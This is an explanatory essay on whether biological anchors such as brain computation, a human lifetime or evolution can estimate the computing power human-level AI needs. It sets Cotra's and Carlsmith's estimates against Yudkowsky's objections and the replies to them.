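# The objection that biology cannot tell us how much computing power human-level AI needs

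## What it means to estimate AI's computing needs from biology

A biological anchor is an estimate of how much computation a living system performs, used as a guide to how much an AI would need. The system may be a working human brain, a child growing to adulthood, or every animal with a nervous system since nervous systems began. A forecaster then estimates when people will be able to afford that much computing power, and treats the date as evidence about when human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, will arrive. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made well-known forecasts from the speed of the brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote a much longer draft report that also drew on childhood, the genome and evolution, and her median date was near 2050. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety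 research, replied that biology cannot supply such a date.

### Computation, running and training

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the rate at which a machine performs them, so a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) lists a graphics chip at about 10^14 FLOP/s for $10,000 and Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s for $1 billion.

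The estimates in this dispute differ so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10^27 is three orders of magnitude, or a thousand times, larger than 10^24. On this scale, an error of a factor of two or three hardly matters, so the calculations below use round numbers.

Training a neural network can take far more computation than running the finished model. A network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training consists of running it on one example after another and adjusting the parameters each time so that it does a little better. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. So a computer fast enough to run a human-level AI might be far too slow to train one.

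Another reason to count training is that it accounts for at least some of the difficulty of creating the software. The oldest complaint against forecasts from hardware is that a fast computer is useless without the right software, which nobody knows how to write. But training, as Carlsmith points out, turns computation and data into software that people could not otherwise have written. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how much of the difficulty training accounts for.

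### From synapses to operations per second

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training and a colleague of Cotra's, consulted more than thirty experts on what rate of computation would suffice to do what a brain does. The method he trusted most starts from the brain's wiring. Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which pass from cell to cell across junctions called synapses. If a computer could reproduce the effect of every spike at every synapse, it would reproduce most of what matters for the brain's performance, or so the argument goes. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the dispute in the blog post *Biological Anchors* (2022), boils the sum down to one line:

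10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10^15 FLOP/s

The fuller version, set out in Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), has a range at each step. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes cross synapses every second. A simple model of a spike's effect on the receiving cell takes about one FLOP, but Carlsmith allows up to a hundred in case the real process is more complicated. Multiplying the low ends gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ends gives 10^17.

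That calculation deliberately leaves out a good deal of biology. Carlsmith counts a process inside a cell only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, and he judges that the brain's slower, less precisely targeted chemical signals would not add much to the total. His estimate could be too low or too high. One research group needed a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron, and modelling a whole brain at that level of detail might take 10^21 FLOP/s. On the other hand, much of the brain's activity may be noise or duplication, and evolution had to work within limits of volume, energy and growth that engineers don't face. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures stronger. He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10^21 at under 10%.

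Carlsmith compares the exercise to studying the only bridge in the area in order to build one. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but not the fewest that would work or how to build a bridge. Similarly, his figure is a rate of computation that would be enough, not necessarily the minimum. It also assumes the right software, which he says may be very hard to create, and enough memory and fast enough connections to keep the processors busy.

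### The anchors in the 2020 report

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, adopted this brain-equivalent rate and estimated how much computation it would take to *train* a transformative AI using the algorithms of 2020. By transformative AI she meant software with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. She made six estimates, gave each a probability, and combined them.

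Three of the six treat the AI as an ordinary neural network of roughly brain size. Cotra judged the network designs of 2020 to be about ten times less efficient than the brain, so she assumed a model that uses 10^16 FLOP for each second of activity at human speed. From the proportions of existing networks she inferred about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than a brain has synapses. The training cost then follows from a formula:

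training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's computation per second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples that a model of that size needs. Cotra fitted K × P^α to data from existing systems and found α to be about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it acted well.

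Cotra considers a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does, and supposes that a brain between a bee's and a mouse's in size would be enough. The model would run at 10^11 FLOP/s and have about 3 × 10^9 parameters, so it would need about 6 × 10^10 training examples. Each example would last an hour, because it takes about that long to see whether a player is learning. Training would therefore take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $200 million at 2020 prices.

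Cotra considered the horizon the most uncertain quantity in the formula. A model that learns to predict the next word of a text gets feedback immediately, and if most useful skills come from that kind of training, H may be only a few seconds. But people also learn new skills quickly, and Cotra suspected that this ability is a product of natural selection, in which feedback on how well an animal learns takes a generation. An AI that had to acquire the ability in a similar way might need horizons of months or years. She therefore split the neural-network estimate into short, medium and long versions, with typical horizons of about half a minute, nine hours and one year. Each step up multiplies the computation required by about a thousand.

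The remaining three estimates come from biology more directly.

For the *lifetime* anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s by the 10^9 seconds a person takes to grow from infancy to full productivity, which gives 10^24 FLOP. She did not believe this would be enough, even if childhood were the right comparison. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on the equivalent of about a hundred human lifetimes of text and was still much less useful than a person at nearly every job. Evolution may also give babies a head start. She therefore set the median "somewhat arbitrarily" at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher. She then gave less weight to the smallest amounts, because some company would already have paid for a training run of that size if it could produce transformative AI. This moved the median to about 10^28.

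The *evolution* anchor is the total computation in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons. Tiny animals account for most of this total. Cotra assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at a typical time, each with a nervous system similar to a nematode worm's, running at 10^4 FLOP/s. Together they would perform 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over about 10^16 seconds.

The *genome* anchor is based on an amount of information, unlike the others, which are based on amounts of computation. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and Cotra supposed that an AI might need to learn only about as many parameters over long horizons as the genome has bytes, instead of hundreds of trillions. She doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact network. She took more seriously the idea that the genome's size is a clue to how small a share of an ordinary network's training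 has to involve long horizons.

The table gives two figures for each anchor because the commonly cited ones, those in *Biological Anchors*, are simpler than the medians in the report itself.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Figure usually quoted (FLOP) | Cotra's median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to about age 32 | 10^24 | 10^27, or 10^28 after adjustment | 5% |
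| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^30 | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, feedback after years | 10^33 | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 10^33 | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 10^36 | 10^38 | 15% |
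| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | A requirement above the evolution anchor | – | – | 10% |

The gaps between the two columns of figures are mostly modest by the standards of the subject, but the figures in the lifetime row differ by a factor of 10,000. The lower figure, 10^24, is something like a measurement of the computation a growing brain does. The forecast used the higher figure, 10^28, which scales up that measurement based on a judgment about machine learning.

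The weights are also matters of judgment. Cotra regarded the long-horizon network as the natural default, if anything a cautious one, and thought it about 80% likely that this much computation or less would be enough. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected researchers to find ways to shorten the feedback, for instance by having people reward good intermediate steps. Tom Davidson, who later built on her model, describes the last row in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) as the possibility that "no amount would be enough". Cotra's own wording is a little weaker. She reserved 10% for any requirement larger than the evolution anchor implies, and in computing dates she assumed that in this case transformative AI would not arrive before 2100. She could see a case for 25% but not for 50%. Part of her reason was that AlphaStar, DeepMind's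 program for playing the video game StarCraft, had used less computation in its entire training than evolution used in one second, by which point evolution had got no further than something like a jellyfish.

### From a requirement to a date

At 2020 prices a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a training run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra assumed that three trends would make such a run affordable for a company or a government. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the amount of computation required every two to three years. The largest budget for a single training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of about 1% of a leading economy's output. With both halving times set at two and a half years, the cost of the 10^33 FLOP run falls to about $150 billion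 by 2040. The budget has grown to about $180 billion by then, so the run becomes affordable at around that year. Cotra put most of her probability on larger requirements, which become affordable later or not at all this century. Alexander reports in *Biological Anchors* that when she combined all the requirements, she got a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

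### The objection and the main replies

In a December 2021 essay that Alexander quotes at length in *Biological Anchors*, Yudkowsky objects that the computation an AI needs depends on how its builders make it think, and that neither a brain nor an evolutionary history is a guide to that. He argues that engineers who understand more will need less computation, by factors nobody can work out in advance, and will probably succeed with a method the forecaster has not imagined. In his view, a steady rate of improvement in today's algorithms is no substitute for such a discovery.

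Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, replied that growth in computing power has driven more of the progress in AI than growth in human research effort. More computation improves results directly, and it also lets researchers run the experiments that help them find better methods. On this view, it is reasonable to base forecasts on hardware, even though ideas matter.

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, gave sceptics a different answer in his essay *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method, but still found it useful. An estimate can be far too crude to predict the year human-level AI will arrive and still show roughly how much computation would probably be more than enough to build it.

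## The case against: the computation needed depends on what the builders know

Karnofsky assumes in his answer that a brain, a childhood or the history of life is at least a rough guide to how much computation an AI would need. Yudkowsky denies this, and gives his fullest reasons in the essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021).

The essay is an invented dialogue, so its lines are easy to misattribute. It opens in 1988, when Yudkowsky was eight, with a character named Eliezer who has Yudkowsky's adult habits of thought but no knowledge of later events. Eliezer argues with Hans Moravec, then with an unnamed person on the internet in 2006, and finally with a character named OpenPhil who defends Cotra's report. Yudkowsky wrote all of their lines, apart from a short exchange with Ray Kurzweil that he recounts as real. The arguments that "Moravec" and "OpenPhil" make below are therefore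 Yudkowsky's idea of what they would argue. At one point OpenPhil claims that its model fits the past very well, and in place of an explanation Yudkowsky inserts a note that he can't predict what they would say. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky complained that the dialogue makes the report seem to assume that today's methods will produce transformative AI, which it does not.

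### Three factors behind one date

Yudkowsky predicts that people will eventually build human-level AI, because brains show that the problem has a solution and researchers keep making progress on it. He thinks dates are much harder to predict. People foresaw aircraft and nuclear weapons but not that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945, and two years beforehand some of them still said they were fifty years away. He thinks this happens because a date usually depends on several causes, and a forecaster who is ignorant of even one of them can get the date badly wrong.

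Yudkowsky names three factors for human-level AI. The first is the computing power available each year, which forecasters can graph, and the trend has been fairly steady. The second is how much people know about minds and algorithms. This knowledge also grows, but nobody has a good way to measure it, and he considers counting scientific papers a silly measure. The third is how much computation it takes to build the AI at each level of knowledge, and he thinks we know almost nothing about that.

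In symbols, let H(t) be the computation that a project can afford in year t, K(t) what researchers know by then, and C(K) the computation they need given that knowledge. Human-level AI becomes possible in the first year when

H(t) ≥ C(K(t))

H rises as hardware improves, and K rises because researchers rarely forget what they have learned. C falls as K rises, because people who understand a problem better can solve it with less brute force. Yudkowsky therefore expects H and C to cross at some point, but the date depends on the height and slope of both lines, and forecasters have a graph only of H.

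Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose everyone knows that a project can afford 10^24 FLOP in year 0 and ten times more every five years after that. The table gives the year human-level AI arrives under five assumptions about C.

| Requirement in year 0 (FLOP) | What happens to the requirement | Year of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | It stays the same | 30 |
| 10^30 | It falls tenfold every ten years | 20 |
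| 10^36 | It falls tenfold every ten years | 40 |
| 10^36 | It falls tenfold every two and a half years | 20 |
| 10^36 | It falls tenfold every ten years, and a discovery in year 10 cuts it by a further factor of 10^9 | 10 |

The answers run from year 10 to year 40, and better data about chips would not narrow that range. The last row is closest to what Yudkowsky expects. Until year 10, the world in that row looks exactly like the one in the third row, where AI is still decades away.

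Yudkowsky compares Moravec to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is good there. Moravec's book *Mind Children* spends chapters on the future of computer chips and on how much computation the retina does. Yudkowsky thinks Moravec could have got all of this right and still known nothing about C.

But the same table suggests a defence. When the requirement falls tenfold every ten years, each extra factor of ten in the starting figure delays the date by only about three years. A forecaster whose figure was wrong by a factor of a thousand would miss by a decade, which is not bad for a forecast of this kind. Yudkowsky has his Moravec character give much the same answer. So the objection succeeds only if biology can't place C even to within a few orders of magnitude, and Yudkowsky believes it can't. He argues that when people build human-level AI, it may use more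 computation than a brain or less, and we can't even call the two equally likely, so there is no reason to put the median at the brain's figure.

### Cotra's version of the falling requirement

Cotra's report assumes that the computation requirement falls over time, halving from her 2020 figures every two to three years. In a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, she explained what she meant by the requirement in a given year. She imagined a team of good researchers, about as large as the one that built DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, with two to five years to solve the task and a very large budget, possibly more money than exists in the world. The smallest budget with which the team's best plan would work measures how hard the task is that year. The requirement is the amount of computation the team would buy with its share of that budget. Cotra admitted that this definition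 was convoluted, but it was the best she had managed after about ten hours' thought.

That is very nearly C(K), with K fixed at what good researchers know in a given year. So both sides agree that the computation needed depends on knowledge and falls over time. Yudkowsky rejects both her starting figures and the smooth decline.

His argument against the smooth decline is partly economic. Researchers want to reach the next result as soon and as cheaply as possible, and they have no particular wish to train a brain-sized network. He therefore expects them to find another route rather than spend thirty years learning to train one a bit more efficiently. His example is mixture-of-experts, a technique that trains smaller networks in pieces and combines them, so a calculation for one large network no longer applies. He didn't expect much of this technique, which has since become common in large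 language models, but he thought thirty years was long enough for something of the sort to turn up.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, explained in the comments why the second factor matters even if, as Shulman replied, computing power has grown far more than the research workforce. The amount of research labour determines how fast algorithms improve, so they would still get better every year if the workforce stayed the same size for twenty years. A forecaster therefore still has to work out how capability depends on algorithms and computation together, which is the problem Yudkowsky started with.

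### The falling IQ

Years before the essay, Yudkowsky made up a joke version of Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In the joke, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. In the essay, he asks the reader to suppose that aliens have confirmed this is true. People would know that they had a problem that got worse every year, but they would have no idea when the world would end, because nobody knows what the minimum IQ is today.

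Later in the essay, Yudkowsky imagines somebody estimating that destroying the world currently takes an IQ of 200, and that the cleverest people alive have an IQ of about 190. The gap is ten points, so the danger begins in fifteen years. The trend and arithmetic are correct, but the answer is worthless because the 200 was a guess. Guessing it in five different ways, with wide error bars on each guess, and averaging the results would not help. Yudkowsky thinks Cotra did something like this with her six anchors. He also suspects that the free choices in her model helped produce its estimate of thirty years, the figure that Platt's law predicts for every forecast of this kind.

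The analogy fits the structure of the forecast well, but it understates the evidence for the number. Nobody has ever destroyed the world, so there is no evidence about the IQ it takes. But there are billions of working human brains, and Carlsmith could at least estimate how much computation one of them does. The analogy would be closer if someone with an IQ of 200 had already destroyed the world once, by methods nobody would use now. That would be some evidence about the minimum IQ, though people could reasonably disagree about how much.

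### Twenty watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that a human-level AI will need 20 watts, or that it should have arrived when engineers could first supply a computer with that much power. Yudkowsky argues that this inference has the same form as the one about computation. Both rest on the assumption that an AI will need about as much of a resource as a brain uses, so the date when people will have that amount can be used to predict when AI will arrive. If this reasoning were valid for computation, it ought to be valid for power.

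An obvious reply is that computers use power in a completely different way from brains. A brain gets its energy from food and uses much of it to pump ions back across cell membranes, whereas a chip runs on electric current that transistors switch on and off. Yudkowsky agrees, and replies that an AI will use computation in a completely different way too. He argues that we notice the mismatch with power only because we know how both systems work, whereas we don't know how a brain uses computation or how the first human-level AI will use it. In his words, "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". He adds that anyone who expects the details to reveal an enormous difference should allow for that difference now.

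Karnofsky answers in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he would take an interest in a power anchor if the world were different. He lists six things that would have to be true:

- People had a sensible way to measure the power that went into useful computing, leaving out waste.
- AI seemed to get systematically better as it used more of this power.
- AI's power use was only now coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's.
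- AI was only now starting to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech recognition, which probably mattered in evolution and which programmers had never managed to reduce to explicit rules.
- AI had begun to show roughly insect-like abilities at about the time it used an insect's worth of power.
- Nobody had a clearly better measure with similar properties.

He thinks power fails the last condition, because the main use of extra power is to do more computation. He implies that computation meets all six conditions well enough to be worth analysing, though he would treat that analysis as one tool among others. He also thinks scientists are more likely to come near the brain's efficiency in their use of computation, which depends on software, than in their use of power, which depends on hardware.

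This is a good answer to the charge that the two anchors are equally worthless. Yudkowsky's example shows that a match in resource use proves nothing by itself, but Karnofsky has other evidence. AI systems have improved as they used more computation, and extra electricity has helped mainly by making that computation possible.

The reply is weaker as a defence of the brain's figure in particular. Most of the six conditions concern whether computation matters to AI, which Yudkowsky never denied. Even if a kind of network improves with more computation, human level could be anywhere on its performance curve. Only the condition about insects links the amount of computation to biology. If machines matched insects when they had an insect's computation, and later matched mice when they had a mouse's, the human brain's figure would be a reasonable guess at the computation human-level AI needs.

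Yudkowsky had used much the same test to reach the opposite conclusion. The Moravec in his dialogue argues that evolution is stupid, so engineers with a brain's worth of computation should soon work out how to use it. Eliezer replies that, on this theory, the supercomputers of 1988 should match spiders better at agility and vision. If Yudkowsky was right about 1988 and Karnofsky was right about 2021, an insect's worth of computation went from too little to roughly enough between those years, as one would expect if the requirement depends on what the builders know. Another possible explanation is that a 1988 computer was fast enough to run a spider's brain but much too slow to train one, so part of what was missing was computation.

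### Whether evolution's bill is relevant to engineers

In Yudkowsky's 2006 scene, a person from the internet estimates that brains performed about 10^43 operations in total before modern humans appeared. (Yudkowsky remembers the real figure only as ten to the forty-something.) This person thinks Moravec's mistake was to count the computation needed to run a brain and forget the computation needed to design one. Yudkowsky replies that this correction repeats the mistake. Evolution makes random changes and keeps the ones that leave more descendants, while engineers think about the problem, invent a design, and let the design learn. He sees no point in comparing how much computation the two processes use.

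Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* independently supports the claim that evolution and AI training work very differently. Pope assumes that a brain adjusts itself only twice a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion adjustments over a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. Each of the brain's adjustments probably also accumulates information better than one of evolution's. Pope calls the evolution of human abilities a very bad reference class for what AI training will produce. His figures count against the evolution anchor but much less against the lifetime anchor, since a brain that makes a billion small adjustments as it learns is at least somewhat like a network in training.

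Yudkowsky goes further and doubts that the quantities in Cotra's formula will even apply to the AI that people eventually build. In Moravec's day, chess programs searched through possible moves and nobody trained them for months beforehand, so Moravec could hardly have estimated how much computation a training phase would need. As late as 2007, the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how customers would rate films, averaged the results of 107 separate models. A modern programmer would expect the team to train one bigger model, but at the time there was no standard way to turn a lot more computation into better results. An AI that learned as it went along, or had some important part that was not a neural network, might have no meaningful number of parameters or training examples to put into Cotra's formula. This is still only a possibility, because the leading systems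 of 2026 are large neural networks with a separate training phase.

Adam Shimi, who was then working on AI alignment, restated the argument in a comment on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He described the possible designs for a mind as a space through which evolution took one path, arriving at human beings. Researchers are taking another path, and unlike evolution, they can have insights. If the two paths run through different regions, we can't use the effort evolution needed to estimate the effort researchers will need. Shimi put the burden of proof on people who use the anchors to show that the paths are connected. He thought Karnofsky had simply assumed that researchers were on the same path as evolution, or a faster one to the same place.

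Another commenter objected that the paths clearly are connected, because researchers know about brains and copy them, and someone who completely reverse-engineered a brain would end up where evolution did, whatever route they took. Shimi answered that studying a brain and borrowing ideas from it is nothing like natural selection. Both points seem right, and they apply to different anchors. If engineers end up with something like a brain, a brain's speed is some guide to how fast a computer they will need to run it. But they could reach that design with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used, or get stuck on the way, so the objection gives little support to the evolution anchor.

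Karnofsky replied to Shimi that a large difference between two processes does not refute a guess that the second will need *no more* computation than the first. He said that the report uses evolution mainly as an upper bound, and that even this anchor implies roughly a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. Shimi had already granted that simulating the whole of evolution in enough detail would produce human-level intelligence, so that much computation would be enough. But he considered the amount so vast, and the necessary level of detail so uncertain, that it had no bearing on when human-level AI would arrive. Karnofsky accepted that the comparisons were loose and depended on intuitions that not everyone shares.

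The argument about paths is therefore strong against anyone who treats evolution's total computation as a central estimate, but much weaker against someone who treats it as a ceiling. Treating it as a ceiling assumes that engineers will not be more wasteful than evolution was. Karnofsky thinks there is good reason to believe this, and Yudkowsky's examples of differences between evolution and engineering do not show that it is false.

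The argument resumed four years later under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a post about whether forecasts like Cotra's had steered the foundation's grants. He summarized his earlier reply to her as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false", and said he had called her dates too late only to answer people who insisted on knowing in which direction she was wrong.

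One defender of the report in that discussion sketched the kind of connection Shimi had asked for. Evolution and human engineering are both far from finding the best possible designs. The defender suggested that the performance of two such processes may depend mainly on how much of the space of designs each has searched, and hardly at all on how it searches. If so, the gap between nature's products and ours at any given date should be about the same across fields, and engineers could measure it in other fields and apply it to minds.

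The defender acknowledged that this was a strange thing to believe about such different mechanisms, and that the existing support was small and fragile. To trust the rule, researchers would have to settle which measurements it covers, collect many more examples, and check that the gap had been similar across fields in, say, 1950 and 2000. They would still have to justify comparing the size of a brain with the size of a neural network, rather than comparing the computation each uses in training. Until then, the connection between the paths is a testable conjecture.

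### Two bad anchors

Near the end of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky offers his opponents a compromise that he does not much believe in. If they insist on using biology, he suggests that they use two anchors, the computation that evolution used to produce brains and the computation of a single brain. As people learn more, the computation needed for human-level AI would move from the first towards the second.

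Yudkowsky supposes that researchers in 1960 knew very little about how to make a mind. If someone had given them a computer of unlimited power, the most efficient way they knew to get a human-level AI might have been to run a huge tournament among programs until some clever ones emerged, which would have taken 10^43 operations. By 2020 researchers had gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, which finds good programs far more efficiently. Yudkowsky reckons that this had cut the requirement by ten orders of magnitude, to about 10^33, near the middle of Cotra's estimates. He expects it to keep falling, because people can make money by finding methods that need less computation.

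These two rough points on the curve C(K) imply a fall of ten orders of magnitude in sixty years. That is a halving every 1.8 years, only slightly faster than the two to three years that Cotra assumed. So if we take Yudkowsky's illustration at face value, he and Cotra roughly agree on the long-run average. They differ on how the fall happens. Yudkowsky thinks a good part of it comes in large steps, when one way of doing AI replaces another, and a sixty-year average is little help in predicting when the next step will come.

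Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented that Cotra's framework already does what Yudkowsky was recommending. Her anchors cover that range, but her model lowers the requirement at a steady rate after 2020. Yudkowsky wanted forecasters to notice that a single change of method had changed the requirement by a very large amount, and to consider whether another such change would come.

He thinks engineers could build a mind that uses fewer operations than a brain, so he does not treat even the lower anchor as a minimum. To imagine how far knowledge could reduce the requirement, he pictures a textbook from the future that explains how to build an AI on a 1995 home computer. He also warns against using the two anchors to predict a date, because some researchers may already know how to reduce the requirement further, and a forecaster outside their laboratory would have no way to tell.

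## The case for hardware: enough computing power makes the design problem easier

Yudkowsky treats hardware and knowledge as separate factors, but people who forecast from hardware think the two are linked. They expect researchers with plenty of computation to learn to use it within years rather than generations, so they think the date of human-level AI depends mostly on when computation becomes plentiful. They use biology as a rough guide to how much is plenty.

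### Engineers and blind evolution

In the simplest argument for this view, Yudkowsky's Moravec character says that evolution is stupid, so engineers with as much computing power as a brain should soon find a way to use it.

Yudkowsky rejects this argument but states it fairly in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He says it would be unfair to suppose that Moravec expected intelligence to appear by magic in any fast enough computer. Moravec could have argued that engineers are "not that incompetent compared to biology" and would need only one or two orders of magnitude more computation than a brain. Moravec put the brain at 10^13 operations per second, so engineers would need 10^14 or 10^15. If computing power doubles every two years, the extra computation delays the predicted date by about seven to thirteen years.

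The argument's weak point is timing. Evolution was unintelligent, but it worked on billions of individuals over an enormous number of generations, whereas engineers would have to succeed within a few years for the hardware date to be much use. The comparison with evolution is a reason to think engineers will eventually match the brain's efficiency, but predicting a date also requires a reason to think the design work will be quick.

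### The input that has grown most

Shulman points out that computing power has grown far more than the research workforce. He suggests that forecasters model computation, labour and time, but concentrate on computation because it has changed the most.

A simple version of the calculation is:

progress = a × (growth in computation) + b × (growth in labour)

Growth here is measured in orders of magnitude, and a and b are the progress that each order of magnitude brings. If computation grew by ten orders of magnitude and labour by two, each order of magnitude of labour would have to bring five times as much progress for labour to explain an equal share. The growth figures alone can't rule that out. Shulman conceded to Kosoy that if computation and labour had always grown in step, nobody could tell which mattered more. He relied instead on evidence that separates the two, such as tests of old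 software on new machines and the effects of sudden changes in hardware, like the arrival of graphics chips that could do general calculations.

In one of those tests, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commissioned a comparison between a modern chess program and Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship. A team could have won that championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget with modern software, or on much less than a thousandth with modern hardware and the old software. Hardware looks more important by this measure. But Christiano pointed out that the answer changes if the goal is to play at the level of 2015, because the old software basically can't reach that level however much computation it gets.

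Kosoy had raised the same difficulty. She doubted that any reasonable amount of extra hardware would let the search method of older chess programs match AlphaGo, or let a scripted chatbot from the 1960s compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu, another commenter, answered that each algorithm has a range over which more computation improves it. Old and new algorithms perform about equally well at the small scales where the old ones work, and new ones are better mainly because they keep improving at larger scales. On this view, new ideas are necessary, but they help in large part by letting researchers use computation they could not have used before. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers some support, suggesting that a few changes that help more at larger scales may account for much of the measured gain from better software.

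Kosoy saw a problem with using Xu's model to defend Cotra. A brain's computation is a reasonable upper bound if researchers can find algorithms as good as evolution's soon after the hardware is ready. But most of Cotra's forecast rests on brain-sized networks trained with 2020 algorithms, which might have stopped improving by then. Charlie Steiner agreed with Shulman and Christiano that software often adapts to the available hardware, but added that it could still change the hardware requirement for human-level AI by more than twenty orders of magnitude.

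Because of these objections, the growth of computation can't show how much computing power human-level AI requires. It does, however, give a reason to expect success sooner when computation is growing quickly, as Shulman concluded. Suppose the requirement is equally likely to be anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude. If the computing power used by the largest projects grows tenfold every year, the chance of reaching the requirement is 10% a year. If it grows tenfold every five years, the chance is 2% a year. Shulman therefore put extra probability on the decade after 2021, when spending was rising fast, and less on later decades, when hardware might have stagnated.

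### Doing without some of the insight

One way to substitute computation for insight is to have computers search for better designs. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, thinks another way matters more. If the designer has far more of some crucial resource, cruder designs will work, so finding a workable one takes less insight.

Kokotajlo's example is an aircraft engine that delivers a hundred times as much power for its weight. With engines like that, people could have flown without the Wright brothers' discoveries, in something as crude as a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a small propeller for steering. He accepts that some designs, such as Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, would have failed even with the better engine.

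He applies the same reasoning to neural networks. If researchers can't find a working design with a brain-sized network and a human lifetime of training, they can make the network ten times larger, train it for ten times as long, and try again. Each round multiplies the training computation by about a hundred. Two rounds would raise the lifetime anchor from 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP, which is also the median Cotra reached for that anchor by other reasoning.

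With unlimited computing power the argument is true, but that doesn't help predict when human-level AI will arrive. Alexander points out in *Biological Anchors* that a computer could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, if it had vastly more computation than exists. In that sense, insight only reduces the computation needed for a task that was already possible, and Cotra's model allows for that under algorithmic progress. Alexander also makes fun of this reasoning. He imagines a Victorian scientist who hopes to reach space by ship and says that you could always stand the ship on its end and climb it, so the only problem left is efficiency. Kokotajlo's argument helps predict a date only if ten or a hundred times a brain's computation is enough to make the problem much easier, which depends on the methods people have.

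Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, gave another version of the argument in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". In Yudkowsky's summary, programming in complicated human ideas doesn't work, and machines have to learn from massive amounts of data. On Shimi's reading, researchers still need good ideas, but the ones that make use of more computation beat the ones that build in human knowledge.

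Yudkowsky partly agrees. He says that the move to training very large networks took much more computation but reduced the need for programmers' labour and, more importantly, their knowledge. But he thinks only some methods let computation replace labour and knowledge in this way. Support vector machines, a popular way of classifying data before deep learning, did not keep improving with more computation. By his account, researchers in 2007 had no standard method that did, so suddenly having as much computation as a brain might have done them little good. By 2020 they had such a method, which made the argument from hardware much more persuasive even though the biology had not changed.

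Kokotajlo also argues that the brain's complexity doesn't show that it will be hard to match, because the brain would look just as intricate even if a simple network ten times its size could do the same things. A brain that large would use ten times as much energy and make birth and movement harder. A much longer childhood would give an animal more chances to be eaten before it had learned enough, so animals benefit from having some behaviour built in as instinct. Much of the brain's complexity may serve to make animals want to reproduce rather than to make them capable. Engineers don't face these problems, so a long list of things the brain does and AI doesn't is almost no evidence that human-level AI is far away.

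Kokotajlo thinks an objection of this kind can work if it shows that AI needs the missing ability and that more computation won't soon provide it. He gives an example about learning from little data. An AI that learned much more slowly than people might never get enough experience of running a company or designing chips, and larger networks might not close the gap. He calls this a good argument but does not accept it, partly because he made up its factual claims without checking them. He also suspects that a sceptic in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight control would take decades to solve, though he considers the case of flight only weak evidence about AI.

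### Slow neurons and fast chips

The brain's computing power is a more generous allowance for human-level AI if the brain uses it inefficiently. Yudkowsky thinks the brain uses it very badly, so he expects skilled engineers to need less. If he is right, the brain's computing power is a safer upper bound on what human-level AI needs, but a worse estimate of the actual amount.

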